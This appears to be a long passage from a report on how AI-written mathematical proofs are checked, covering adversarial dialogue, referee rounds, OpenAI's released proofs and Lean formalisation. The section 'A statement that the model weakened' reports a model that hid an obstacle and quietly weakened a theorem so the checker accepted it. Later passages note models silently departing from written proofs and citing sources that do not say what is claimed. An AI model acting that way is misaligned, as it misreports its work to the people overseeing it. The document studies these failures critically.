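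Checking the arithmetic revealed that one bound was too weak to be useful and that a table contradicted the text around it. These checks take little effort, and a person who cannot follow the proof can do some of them. But they cannot detect that a correctly calculated number describes the wrong situation, as happened when the proof used the Farmer's spending in a game without a buyer.

New sessions were especially valuable in Weinhold's project. One found the flaw involving the Farmer's money, others finished the calculation that had seemed too hard in earlier sessions, and another proposed the fluid limit. Weinhold concludes that starting new conversations matters at least as much as using models from different companies. Early assumptions tend to persist in a long conversation, and the model may keep repairing an approach that a model in a new session would abandon.

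The new sessions also had narrower tasks and better summaries than the old ones, and the successful auditor had 54 minutes of uninterrupted work and explicit instructions to find fatal flaws. An old session with the same instructions might have found some of the same problems. A single audit by a new session can also miss errors, since the false claim about costs lasted until the second round.

The information available to a new session also depends on what the challenger provides. Weinhold's sessions received documents that listed what the collaborators had proved, what remained conditional and which approaches had failed. This saves time, but if a document lists a false claim as proved, the new session starts with that mistake. An auditor therefore needs the full proof, the rules of the problem and permission to doubt the summary.

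The assumptions that lasted longest were those every participant shared, as the model of repeated rounds predicts. Using models from different companies only partly solves the problem of shared assumptions. Schwartz had GPT and Gemini check Claude's detailed calculations and took agreement among all three as a good sign, but in a few cases all three had missed the same terms.

### What the records leave out

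As with the historical cases, people mostly write up successes. A challenger who learns nothing, or who persuades a model to abandon a correct argument, may never write about it. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a protocol for using AI in economic theory, would preserve some of this evidence. A separate model tries to break each important claim, and a person investigates its objections. The record includes false alarms and checks that found nothing.

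None of the projects had a control group, although Chen and colleagues made one informal comparison by giving the conjugate gradient question directly to GPT-Pro. Its answer also included precise rates without the bounds needed to support them. This suggests that the mistake is easy for a model to make, but the comparison does not separate the effect of questioning from that of a much longer search with many agents.

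These accounts also come from the participants themselves, and they sometimes conflict about who did what. One passage in *Iteris* credits human inspection with detecting the unsupported rate, while another credits a review stage that followed a human request. The Brussels university VUB announced the eigenvalue result in *ChatGPT can autonomously provide mathematical proofs*, which says that the model solved the problem "independently", but the paper calls human experts essential. Weinhold wrote her paper with Claude's help and had to correct the models when they credited her with the idea of the fluid limit. Schwartz's account appears on the website of Anthropic, which makes Claude.

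Publishing the raw material helps outsiders check such claims. Verbeken and colleagues print the four drafts and link to all seven threads, although the first two threads are reruns because the team had not kept its earliest conversations. According to the paper, the second draft repairs the lemma about angles, but the lemma's text is unchanged from the first draft, and the repair appears only in the third.

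## What public scrutiny of released AI proofs has found

The people in the recorded dialogues were helping to finish the proofs they questioned. Once a company publishes an AI-written proof, anyone can criticize it, and critics with different training are less likely to overlook the same problem. But critics choose which proofs to read, and they can rarely question the model that wrote the proof. Instead, the company usually responds by defending, revising or withdrawing it.

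### First Proof's first round

On 5 February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten lemmas from papers they had not yet published, and gave people a week to prove them using AI. This was the first round of First Proof, which also supplied test proofs for some of the experiments described earlier. The organisers had their own proofs of all ten lemmas. They did not grade the answers and left participants to discuss them informally on an online forum (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*).

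OpenAI posted answers to all ten problems on 14 February. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that six had a high chance of being correct, but Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reported that mathematicians had already pointed to possible holes in at least one of the six. By 20 February, OpenAI had decided that one of the six, its answer to problem 2, was wrong, but it still thought the other five were probably correct. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) credits the organisers' commentary and further analysis by the community for the changed view of problem 2.

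This resembles a short adversarial dialogue: OpenAI made a claim, outsiders disputed it, and OpenAI conceded within six days. The outsiders had an unusual advantage because the organisers had just published their own solutions. Before posting the answers, OpenAI's researchers had asked the model to expand or clarify parts of some proofs after hearing from experts. They had also set up a back-and-forth between the model and ChatGPT, partly for verification. OpenAI does not say what these checks found in the answer to problem 2.

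Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* later counted five apparently correct answers from OpenAI and six from Google's Aletheia system, though experts still disagreed about one of Google's. Together, the two companies had at least partially solved about eight of the ten problems. The faulty answers tended to overstate a published result they cited or to have a crucial mistake buried in a tedious calculation.

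### Thirty referees and 39 solutions

For the second round, in June, the organisers themselves ran four AI systems on ten new problems and recruited 30 specialists as referees. Two or three referees examined each solution without knowing which system had written it. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. An error counted as minor only if the referee was confident that a specialist could fix it without anyone having to review the correction.

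| System | Passed | Major revisions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Princeton Momus | 1 | 0 | 9 |

In total, 17 of the 39 solutions passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. ProofCouncil has only nine results because server errors stopped it from answering one problem, and the Momus team reported technical faults that had corrupted its run. Stronger models have since replaced the ones these systems used.

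The referees met for two days. If all 30 worked throughout, they spent about 60 person-days on the 39 solutions, or about a day and a half on each. According to Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more.

The referees could not question the systems, because each system had to answer in one attempt. This probably mattered most for the three solutions that needed major revisions. One referee thought an expert would need between two days and a week to fix ProofCouncil's answer to problem 10. In a dialogue, a challenger could have asked the system to fill the gaps itself.

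The referees also had to resolve their own doubts. One of them found a step unclear in a solution to problem 2, but further analysis showed that it followed immediately from a formula in some linear algebra textbooks. An author who could reply would have settled the doubt by citing one of those textbooks.

### Citations in place of the difficult step

Abouzaid and colleagues noticed that the AI solutions often handled routine parts in meticulous detail but passed quickly over the hardest steps. The solutions commonly did this by citing a source. Going by the editors' summaries, nine of the 22 failed solutions relied at an essential point on a source that did not support them.

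The subtlest example came from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to problem 5, which concerns an equation for heat in a rod with random disturbances. The problem asks whether the rod can have more than one invariant distribution, a statistical state that stays the same over time. ChatGPT cited a theorem as if it applied to every starting state, but it covers only "almost every" state, which allows exceptions, just as almost every number between 0 and 1 is irrational but 1/2 is not. The exceptions could matter because a second invariant distribution might consist entirely of them. One referee identified the misquotation, and the editors remarked that a non-expert would have had trouble isolating it. ProofCouncil's solution, which passed as essentially flawless, established a closely related property by a different argument, so the claim that ChatGPT failed to justify is probably true.

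A citation can also hide an open problem. Problem 3 concerns weights that add up to 1, each attached to a coin that lands heads with probability p. The task is to find every p for which, whatever the weights, the total weight of the heads is at least p with probability at least p. This fails for p = 0.4, because with three equal weights at least two coins have to land heads, which has only a 35.2% chance. The UCLA system and ChatGPT each produced a claimed proof of the inequality for every p up to 1/3, using lemmas attributed to published papers. The referees could not find the lemmas in those papers. They constructed a counterexample to one of the UCLA system's lemmas and pointed out that a slightly weaker form of one of ChatGPT's is an unproved conjecture.

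On problem 4, ChatGPT quoted a theorem almost identical to the one it had to prove and attributed it to Proposition 9.1 of a paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem. The paper contains no such statement, but a challenger would have had to check the paper to know that.

On the same problem, Momus made a mistake that could be found without a library. The problem compares two four-dimensional boxes, and Momus began with two inequalities about their side lengths. A referee multiplied every side length by a number c, which multiplied the left-hand side of each inequality by c⁴ and the right-hand side by c⁵. A large enough c makes the right-hand side larger, and a small enough c makes the left-hand side larger, so both inequalities are false. Trying extreme cases like this is one of the challenger's moves in adversarial dialogue.

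On problem 8, the referees found a step they could neither accept nor refute. ProofCouncil cited two papers for a fact about matroids, structures that generalise linear independence, but one paper proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant. The referees thought the fact was probably true, but after spending a lot of time on it they had only ideas for a proof. As with Dehn's lemma, finding the gap was easier than filling it. The editors rejected the solution.

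### OpenAI's ten results

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced solutions to ten open problems. An internal model found the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model then proved the results in Lean.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined 18 assessments of individual chapters and found no surviving confirmed error in a principal result. They organised and took part in the review project, so their audit is better evidence of what reviewers checked than of whether the mathematics is right. They also warn that the 18 assessments did not come from 18 independent reviewers. Chapters 4, 6 and 9 each have only one assessment.

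The depth of the checking also varied. One reviewer of Chapter 1 independently recalculated its central constant, about 0.6044, but did not rederive all the estimates behind it. The reviewer would therefore have caught a wrong final formula but could have missed a gap in the estimates.

The most serious reservations are about Chapter 8, which proves Ehrhart's volume conjecture. The conjecture limits the volume of a convex shape whose centre of mass is the only point inside it with whole-number coordinates (in the plane, the limit is 4.5). One reviewer asked for minor revisions, and another asked for major revisions because several analytic steps were too compressed to check fully. Neither had found an error. A later paper by another mathematician describes the shapes that reach the limit, but it does not fill in the compressed steps. OpenAI's Lean proof establishes the formal version of the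 inequality, so the reservations are about whether the written argument is complete. They would affect the theorem only if the formal statement did not accurately express the conjecture.

Outsiders tested some of the other results by building on them. Chapter 7 shows that certain approximation problems are hard. One is to find the point of a regular grid closest to a given point. OpenAI proved that it is hard to get within a factor of n^(1/400) of the shortest distance in n dimensions. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a later paper by Song that raises this factor to almost n^(1/8), which in a million dimensions is an increase from about 1.04 to almost 5.6. If the definitions and assumptions match, Song's theorem implies OpenAI's, so a mistake in OpenAI's written proof would no longer put its conclusion in doubt. But readers can't learn from a stronger theorem whether the original proof has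 a hidden assumption.

The most prominent complaint about these results was that they failed to credit earlier work. Scientific American reported that the sphere-packing proof relies on an argument presented as original, although a mathematician named Miller and a collaborator had published it in 2016. *On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations* describes an online search that returned a 2016 paper as its first hit. First Proof's referees had found similar omissions, including solutions to problem 2 that reused even the labels from an uncited paper. A proof with a missing citation can still be correct, but it is harder to challenge because readers cannot compare the argument with its source and check that the original conditions still hold.

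### The lost overbar

Chapter 6 deals with quantum parallel repetition, in which players play n copies of a game at once and try to win them all. In August, Sienicki and Sienicki reported what looked like a serious error in one of its lemmas. The written condition was

(1 / (n − |D|)) · Σ P(W̄ᵢ | W_D) > δ,

where the sum runs over the copies that are not in a chosen set D. W_D means that the players win every copy in D, Wᵢ means that they win copy i, and the bar over Wᵢ means that they do not. The condition therefore states that the players' average chance of *losing* one of the other copies, given that they have won all those in D, is more than δ.

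This kind of condition is useful because it means that at least one of the other copies has a greater than δ chance of being lost. Adding that copy to D multiplies the probability of winning every copy in D by less than 1 − δ. If δ is 0.1 and the condition holds for 20 such steps, the probability falls below 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

The software that converted the PDF to text had dropped the bar, so the condition appeared to concern the average chance of winning. Players who are certain to win every copy satisfy this altered condition for any δ below 1, but adding copies to D does not lower their chance of winning. The objection was therefore correct about the altered formula, which was not the one in the manuscript. Sienicki and Sienicki withdrew the objection after looking at the typeset version, and revised their report on 25 August, 24 days after OpenAI had released the proof.

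Arguing about the altered formula would not have exposed this mistake. A challenger could easily repeat it, because text pasted from a PDF into a chatbot may lose bars, minus signs or exponents in the same way. The challenger should compare the formula with the typeset page before disputing a step.

### Nielsen's objection to the Connes counterexample

Chapter 4 of the ten results concerns a conjecture that Alain Connes published in 1982. Every group has a von Neumann algebra, which for an infinite group is roughly an algebra of infinite matrices built from the group. Different groups can have the same algebra. For example, the two groups of order 4, the rotations of a square and a pair of independent two-way switches, both have the algebra of lists of four complex numbers, added and multiplied entry by entry. Connes conjectured that different ICC groups with property (T), a strong form of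 rigidity, never have the same algebra. A group is ICC if every element x except the identity has infinitely many conjugates, which are the elements of the form gxg⁻¹.

OpenAI's counterexample is an infinite family of such groups, no two of them isomorphic, that all have the same algebra. Nielsen argued that the counterexample fails.

The conjecture is false whether or not OpenAI's groups work. Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity*, constructed a separate pair of groups that refutes it. Zhou worked independently of OpenAI at the same time, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. A manuscript on Anthropic's website, *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, gives an explicit pair. Both of its groups combine the points in four-dimensional space with whole-number coordinates and a certain group of 4 × 4 integer matrices. The matrices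 form a subgroup of their own in one group, but a twist in how the two parts combine prevents this in the other. The rotations of a square differ from the pair of switches in the same way.

These pairs do not establish OpenAI's stronger claim about an infinite family. According to MathWorld, the family also answers whether only finitely many groups of this kind can share an algebra. If Nielsen were right about the whole family, this question would be open again unless someone had another construction.

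But OpenAI proved the infinite-family theorem in Lean, and Sienicki and Sienicki report that the main formal proofs contain no placeholders for missing steps. Nielsen's objection can therefore refute the theorem only if the formal statement means something different from the written one. Critics also alleged such a mismatch in OpenAI's later Navier–Stokes result. The objection could still identify a flaw in the written argument, though the audit's only assessment of Chapter 4 was that the main construction is sound. On this evidence, the objection does not show that OpenAI lacks a counterexample.

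Simpson's dispute with Kapranov and Voevodsky lasted 15 years partly because each side could suspect that the other's argument was wrong. The dispute over Connes's conjecture is easier to settle because other people found separate counterexamples and a computer checked OpenAI's theorem. People can rely on either kind of evidence without finding the mistake in the opposing argument.

### Seven hundred manuscripts in a day

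On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that an internal model had written on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used.

Someone inside or outside OpenAI had therefore found the error within about a day. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Shurui Liu, 2026) reports that about half of the release was unverified when it appeared. The three withdrawn manuscripts were presumably in that half, because Lean would not have accepted a proof that depended on the wrong sign. OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts within days.

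A more systematic check found many more mistakes. Liu reports that OSVerify, the AI checker by Nie and colleagues, found a nontrivial mistake in each of 11 manuscripts from the release. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions still held after revision. The expert confirmation matters because Liu works with OSVerify's developers and presents the checker as one of the group's own tools.

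If the 11 manuscripts were a random sample, we could be 95% confident that at least 71% of the release, or more than 500 manuscripts, contains a mistake of this kind. The sample may not have been random, and a manuscript with a mistake can still have a correct theorem. Even so, the first few days of public scrutiny led to only 17 withdrawals and revisions, or 2.4% of the release. That figure depends more on how many manuscripts people had examined than on how many were sound.

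Some of the results quickly attracted outside work. Several manuscripts refute conjectures by Irving Kaplansky about group algebras, which consist of sums of group elements with numerical coefficients. One of these conjectures was that if ab = 1 in such an algebra, then ba = 1. *A Note on the OpenAI Construction of Counterexamples* (2026) cites two papers by outsiders on related counterexamples, posted on 13 and 15 October. Researchers who adapt a construction have to understand why it works, which gives them a reason to examine its steps. But according to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), the two main Kaplansky results already had Lean proofs, so this attention went to some of the results that needed it least.

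### How long errors took to appear

| Released proof | What critics found | Time after release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's answer to First Proof problem 2 | The proof was wrong | Six days at most |
| Three of the October manuscripts | One sign error | About a day |
| Eleven of the October manuscripts | A mistake in each, with the main conclusions intact | Less than two months |
| Chapter 6 of the ten results | An apparent error that came from a lost overbar | Withdrawn by day 24 |
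| Chapter 8 of the ten results | Steps too compressed to check | Still unresolved after 40 days |

These times are far shorter than the 11 years that passed before Heawood reported the flaw in Kempe's proof. Critics now have AI checkers, and a famous problem or a large company attracts readers at once. But, as with the historical cases, the times cover only faults that somebody has reported, and the October manuscripts are only two months old.

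The record gives no false-alarm rate either. For the ten results, the lost overbar produced a false alarm, and Nielsen's objection appears to be another as far as the theorem is concerned. No objection has led to a confirmed error in a principal result. These ten results had Lean proofs, which left few real errors in the theorems for critics to find, so the record doesn't show that critics are usually mistaken. In First Proof, referees failed more than half of the solutions, which had no Lean proofs, and could usually say what was missing.

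False alarms about published proofs also do more harm than those in a private dialogue, where a model can answer a mistaken objection in minutes. A public objection may circulate for weeks, and readers who saw it may never see the withdrawal. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend keeping withdrawn objections on record, with the reasons for withdrawing them, so that later critics don't raise them again.

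### Proofs that nobody has challenged

Outsiders have probably not read most of the October release closely. *What the Machine Invented* surveys 38 of the 372 families of results, about a tenth, for new mathematical techniques, but it does not check the Lean code. At First Proof's rate of a day and a half per solution, refereeing all 722 manuscripts would take about 1,100 working days. The true figure is probably higher, because First Proof limited solutions to 12 pages and one of the Kaplansky manuscripts has 28.

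A lack of complaints about a manuscript is therefore weak evidence that its proof is sound. As an invented example, suppose that 20% of unverified proofs have a serious flaw, that critics read one proof in ten, and that they find 80% of the flaws in what they read. Among the proofs without a reported flaw, 18.7% would still be seriously flawed. If critics read every proof, the figure would be 4.8%. Someone deciding whether to rely on one of these proofs should find out who has read it and what they checked, since an unread proof draws no objections even if it is flawed.

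Many reviews of a proof may all be of the same kind. Liu describes a number theory paper in which 12 rounds of review by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and the coding tool Codex running GPT-6 Astra found no error. OSVerify, using the older GPT-5.6 Sol, then found one.

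## What formal verification exposes and what it misses

Human and AI readers can skip a step in a written proof without noticing, as happened in the twelve rounds of AI review that missed the error OSVerify later found. Lean, the proof assistant that checked many of OpenAI's results, requires every condition that a step needs to appear in the file. But Lean cannot check whether a formal theorem means the same thing as the written one, or whether a formal proof follows the written argument, so hidden assumptions can survive if either differs from the written version.

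### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean file contains definitions, statements and proofs. Most files draw on a shared library called mathlib, which has nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*).

The person or model writing a proof in Lean mostly gives short commands, such as "apply this theorem" or "simplify". Lean's elaborator expands these commands into a complete formal proof, and a much smaller part of Lean, the kernel, then checks every inference. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion started by Rute (2025), Lean users consider how far to trust the result. One participant explained that the elaborator has bugs and may let an incorrect proof through, but that the kernel should catch it. So nobody has to know how a model found a proof, as long as the kernel accepts it.

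The kernel establishes a theorem only relative to axioms, statements that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs three standard axioms, and a command lists the axioms a theorem depends on. An author who cannot prove a step can write the placeholder "sorry" instead of a proof. The file still compiles, with a warning, and the placeholder appears in the list of axioms. A university lecture, *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, teaches students to use this list to tell a full proof from a conditional one.

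The list of axioms matters because the warning can fail. In 2025, a Lean user noticed that some proofs published with DeepSeek-Prover-V2, the model behind the order-396 count, were invalid because a bug in an old version of Lean had inserted placeholders without a warning. The list would have revealed them. The kernel has had bugs too. As a common precaution, someone trustworthy writes the theorem's statement in advance, with "sorry" in place of the proof. A separate program then confirms that the submitted file proves exactly that statement from permitted axioms.

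Even a clean list of axioms does not rule out an unproved assumption. If an author adds an unproved result to the theorem's hypotheses instead of declaring it as an axiom, the list does not change, and only someone who reads the theorem's statement will notice the assumption.

### One assumption in a step, a definition and a statement

Suppose a written proof goes from bc = bd to c = d without mentioning that the step requires b ≠ 0. Lean exposes this assumption because its rule for cancelling b takes two inputs, a proof that bc = bd and a proof that b ≠ 0. To use the rule, the author has to prove that b ≠ 0, add it to the theorem as a hypothesis, or leave a visible "sorry" in place of the missing proof.

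A definition can still hide an assumption. On paper, 1/0 has no value, but Lean's Mathlib library sets x/0 to 0 for every real x. This causes no contradiction, because rules such as cancellation still require a nonzero divisor. But the claim "some real number x satisfies 1/x = 0" is false on paper and true in Lean, where x = 0 is a solution. Someone who copied the claim into Lean without adding x ≠ 0 could get a valid proof of something they did not mean.

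The statement itself can also be wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. This version compiles but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice this particular mistake, since nobody can prove a false statement.

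A mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. In the extreme case, nothing satisfies the hypotheses and the theorem is vacuously true. For example, no simple group of order 396 exists, so Lean would accept a proof that every such group has exactly one Sylow 2-subgroup, and also a proof that every such group has a thousand. One wrongly copied hypothesis can make a theorem vacuous, and Lean's kernel will not detect the error because it "only checks proofs, not statements" (*From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs*, 2026).

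### Fifty theorems from the *Annals*

Translating a theorem into Lean can expose an unstated hypothesis before anyone tries to prove the formal version. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, spent ten months translating by hand the main theorems of 50 papers published in the journal since 2020. The resulting collection, AnnalsChallenge, contains only statements, so that others can try to prove them formally.

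The team reviewed each translation in depth for missing hypotheses and wrong edge cases, then ran several AI audits with Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. For 32 papers, the audits found nothing of mathematical significance. For 7, they found that the published theorem was false as stated because it omitted an assumption, usually a trivial one. For the other 11, they found mistakes in the team's own translation.

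One of the seven is a theorem about thresholds. It concerns random subsets of a finite set, such as a network formed by including each possible link independently with probability p. Adding links can never destroy some properties, such as being connected. The threshold for such a property is the value of p at which the network has it with probability 1/2. The theorem bounds the threshold above by the product of a constant, log ℓ and a quantity that is often easier to estimate. ℓ is the size of the largest set of links that has the property but would lose it if any link were removed.

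Now let the property be "there is at least one link". A set of links that has this property and no unneeded links contains exactly one link, so ℓ = 1. Since log 1 = 0, the theorem implies that the threshold is at most 0. But with three possible links, the threshold solves (1 − p)³ = 1/2, so it is about 0.21. The theorem needs the hypothesis that ℓ is at least 2, which the paper does not state.

Browning and colleagues list ten such slips in nine papers. These include a typo and a missing condition that the human reviewers had caught on their own. Five of the ten involve very small or empty cases, such as a polynomial of degree 2 or an empty set. A challenger who tried extreme cases could have found those five without reading the proofs. Others come from conventions that specialists take for granted, such as the assumption that the sets in a theorem are measurable (have a well-defined size).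 One condition appears in its paper's abstract and in a corollary but not in the theorem.

The intended theorems all appear to be true, so the result does not mean that nearly a fifth of papers in the *Annals* are mistaken. The sample is also not representative, since 36 of the 50 statements came from the easiest of five levels of difficulty. The finding is that even careful authors and referees leave conditions unstated when they all make the same assumptions.

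Lean's kernel found none of these slips, because the collection has no proofs for it to check. People and AI models found them by comparing each paper with a formal version. The formal version helped because it specifies exactly which values each variable may take, so an auditor can try the smallest. Anyone who later tried to prove the uncorrected statements in Lean would have run into the same conditions.

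Experienced Lean users made the 11 mistakes in translation, and an in-depth review by the same team missed them. Nobody has found any more since the release, and by 2 October 2026 outside teams had submitted accepted proofs of 40 of the 50 statements. A proof rules out any mistake that would have made the formal statement false. Buzzard applies similar reasoning to the company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. He has met no one who claims to have checked its definitions carefully, and he thinks the best evidence that the formal statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If someone had defined one of the groups wrongly, the classification would probably have been false. This reasoning does not help with mistakes that make a theorem weaker.

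### How often formal statements miss their target

Misformalisation, where a formal statement differs in meaning from the written one, is common even in carefully maintained collections. Formal Conjectures, a collection run by Google DeepMind, held 3,604 statements on 2 October 2026. Browning and colleagues report that its maintainers had by then merged 511 corrections of misformalised statements. That is about one correction for every seven statements, although some may have needed several.

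AI-written formalisations can also differ from their papers in more obvious ways. OpenAI's October release included Lean code for 290 theorems, and Xena reports that in around 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who knows only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could still be misled.

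Another manuscript in the release requires a two-dimensional complex, a shape built from points, edges and triangles. According to *LeanReviewBench* (2026), the formal version omits this requirement, and OpenAI acknowledges the omission in its notes. Dropping "two-dimensional" strengthens a theorem about all two-dimensional complexes, but weakens one claiming that a two-dimensional complex with some property exists. Of the 197 judgements in *LeanReviewBench* about whether formal and written statements match, 110 are negative. This is not an error rate for Lean projects in general, because the items were chosen to test reviewers, and GPT-6 Astra made most of the initial judgements.

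Tests that check only whether the code compiles can miss mistakes in the formal statement. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, point out that a statement may compile while omitting hypotheses, changing a variable's domain or making a vacuous claim. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) measured the effect on olympiad-style problems in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*. The best published scores were 97% for translating the problems and 69% for proving them. If the two kinds of failure were independent, a system that did both would succeed about 67% of the time. The measured success rate was about 36% when the formal proof also had to match the original problem.

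Those models are now old, and newer systems do better. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes a system that formalised 20 papers on optimisation. Experts judged 473 of its 494 items, or 95.7%, faithful to the source. All the items had compiled, including the 21 unfaithful ones, about one per paper. An unfaithful item may be harmless in a minor lemma but serious in a definition on which everything else depends.

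### A statement that the model weakened

*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes a project in which a proof assistant exposed an assumption and accepted a change. Zoe Paraskevopoulou directed Claude Opus 4.6 in proving that one stage of a compiler preserves the behaviour of programs, using Rocq, a proof assistant that works much like Lean. The model wrote about 7,800 lines of proof in roughly 96 hours.

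In one case of the proof, the model assumed without proof that certain variables could never coincide. It had left two gaps marked with Rocq's equivalent of "sorry", and both turned out to depend on this assumption, which was false. To finish the proof, the model had to add a separate argument for when the variables coincide.

The other problem was in a statement about programs that may never stop. Each program starts with a supply of "fuel", which falls with every step. The model was supposed to show that if the original program runs out of fuel, the compiled program also runs out when it starts with at least as much. This is false because compiling can shorten a program. One example takes three steps before compiling and two after, so with two units of fuel the original runs out and the compiled version finishes.

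The model found this obstacle but did not report it. Instead, it removed the words "at least as much" from the claim and chose a fuel supply of zero. Any program runs out of fuel if it starts with none. The weakened statement was nearly trivial, but it was true, so Rocq accepted its proof.

Paraskevopoulou caught the change during work on the final theorem, where the original statement mattered. Later steps can expose a change to an intermediate result because they depend on it. No later step depends on the main theorem, so a person has to compare it with what the author set out to prove.

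### The dispute over the Navier–Stokes paper

Even when a formally verified theorem faithfully states a paper's main result, the written proof may still be unsound. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) report in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that about ten thousand agents found the proof in 88 hours, and that formalising and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours. The formal theorem is proved, and the dispute is over whether the Lean proof gives readers any reason to trust the argument in the 166-page paper.

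Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that a valid Lean proof does not show that the informal proof it was meant to translate is correct. Their simplest example is the claim that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The factorisation is wrong because it gives −1 at x = 0, where p(x) is 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct roots, which give (x − 1)²(x + 1).

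The result follows because the model usually revises its formal proof until the kernel accepts it, and acceptance means only that the proof establishes the theorem. When the written argument is wrong, the model can succeed only by departing from it. A model told to formalise the order-396 count would have to do the same. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) also found that models trained to formalise proofs do not stay faithful to a written proof when someone alters part of it.

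Bastounis and colleagues then compare OpenAI's paper with its Lean code. Lemma 8.6 in the paper concerns an operation that undoes a derivative in a fixed direction, applied to a function F on a two-dimensional surface. The lemma bounds the first m derivatives of the result using the first m + 4 derivatives of F. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5 derivatives of F, so it is weaker.

The written lemma still seems to be right. Its proof breaks F into waves, each with a frequency k. Because m + 4 derivatives of F are bounded, the size of each wave shrinks at least as fast as 1/|k|^(m+4). Undoing the derivative can multiply this by about |k|, and taking m derivatives by |k|^m, which leaves 1/|k|³. In two dimensions, the number of waves with frequency close to a given size grows in proportion to that size, so the total is comparable to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which is finite. Lean's proof uses one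 more derivative than it needs, so the two versions differ, but neither is wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct. They also found a second mismatch, where the formal and written versions give different bounds on the effect of pressure and use different methods to prove them. These mismatches matter most to someone who wants to reuse an intermediate result. A mathematician who takes Lemma 8.6 from the paper relies only on the written argument, because the computer checked a different lemma.

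They also argue that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, and that doing so is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. This limit applies to handling all possible texts, so it is weak evidence of how often translation fails on actual papers. The experts who audited *Paper2Lean*'s output found that translation usually succeeded.

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, takes a different view of the mismatches. He regards mistakes in stating a problem as serious but is less concerned about differences in how a proof is argued if the theorem still holds (Cole, 2026, *Millennium Prize Problems Status Update*). That works for someone who wants to know whether the theorem is true, and Bastounis and colleagues agree that the Lean code settles this. But it does not help someone who wants to know whether the written argument has a gap, because the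 model may have found and repaired the gap during translation without reporting it.

Martin Vechev's group at ETH Zurich has built HumanLean to make such differences easier to see. According to Cole, the group found inconsistencies in mathematics published by OpenAI and Axiom, and in 29 other AI-assisted proofs that it audited. HumanLean produces more readable formalisations that state their assumptions and the outside results they use. In a test on nine papers, human reviewers found no mismatches between paper and code. This is promising, but a system that produced a mismatch in a quarter of papers would still have about a 1 in 13 chance of producing none in nine papers.

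### The four faults under each check

Lean and adversarial dialogue have different weaknesses, which show when we compare them on the four kinds of fault a proof can have.

| Fault | Formal verification in Lean | Adversarial dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| False step | The kernel rejects it, but a model may replace it without reporting the change | Finds it if the challenger picks that step and can judge the answer |
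| Unjustified step | The author must prove it or leave it visible as an axiom, placeholder or hypothesis | Finds it if the challenger does not accept a plausible citation |
| Unstated hypothesis | The author must add it before the proof can work, but a reader has to notice the addition | Often finds it by trying extreme cases, unless both sides take it for granted |
| Proof of a different statement | Accepts it | Finds it if someone compares the last line with the claim |

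Lean is much better than adversarial dialogue at finding the first two faults. A challenger checks only some of the steps, and experiments on proofs with known flaws show that AI checkers can miss a third or more of the errors in research proofs. Lean's kernel checks every step of a formal proof, and its result doesn't depend on how confident or agreeable the model is. If a model abandons a correct step under pressure, a formal proof of that step shows that it was correct.

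But the table holds only if the formal proof follows the written one. People who formalise their own arguments usually try to follow them closely, because they want to know whether the argument works. *(auto)formalization, but why* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of the Liquid Tensor Experiment. In December 2020, the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for a computer check of one of his own proofs, and a large team completed it in July 2022. A model told only to produce something that compiles has no such reason to preserve the argument. A challenger who wants to learn about the written proof therefore has to ask the model to report every place where the formal version needed a different argument or an extra condition.

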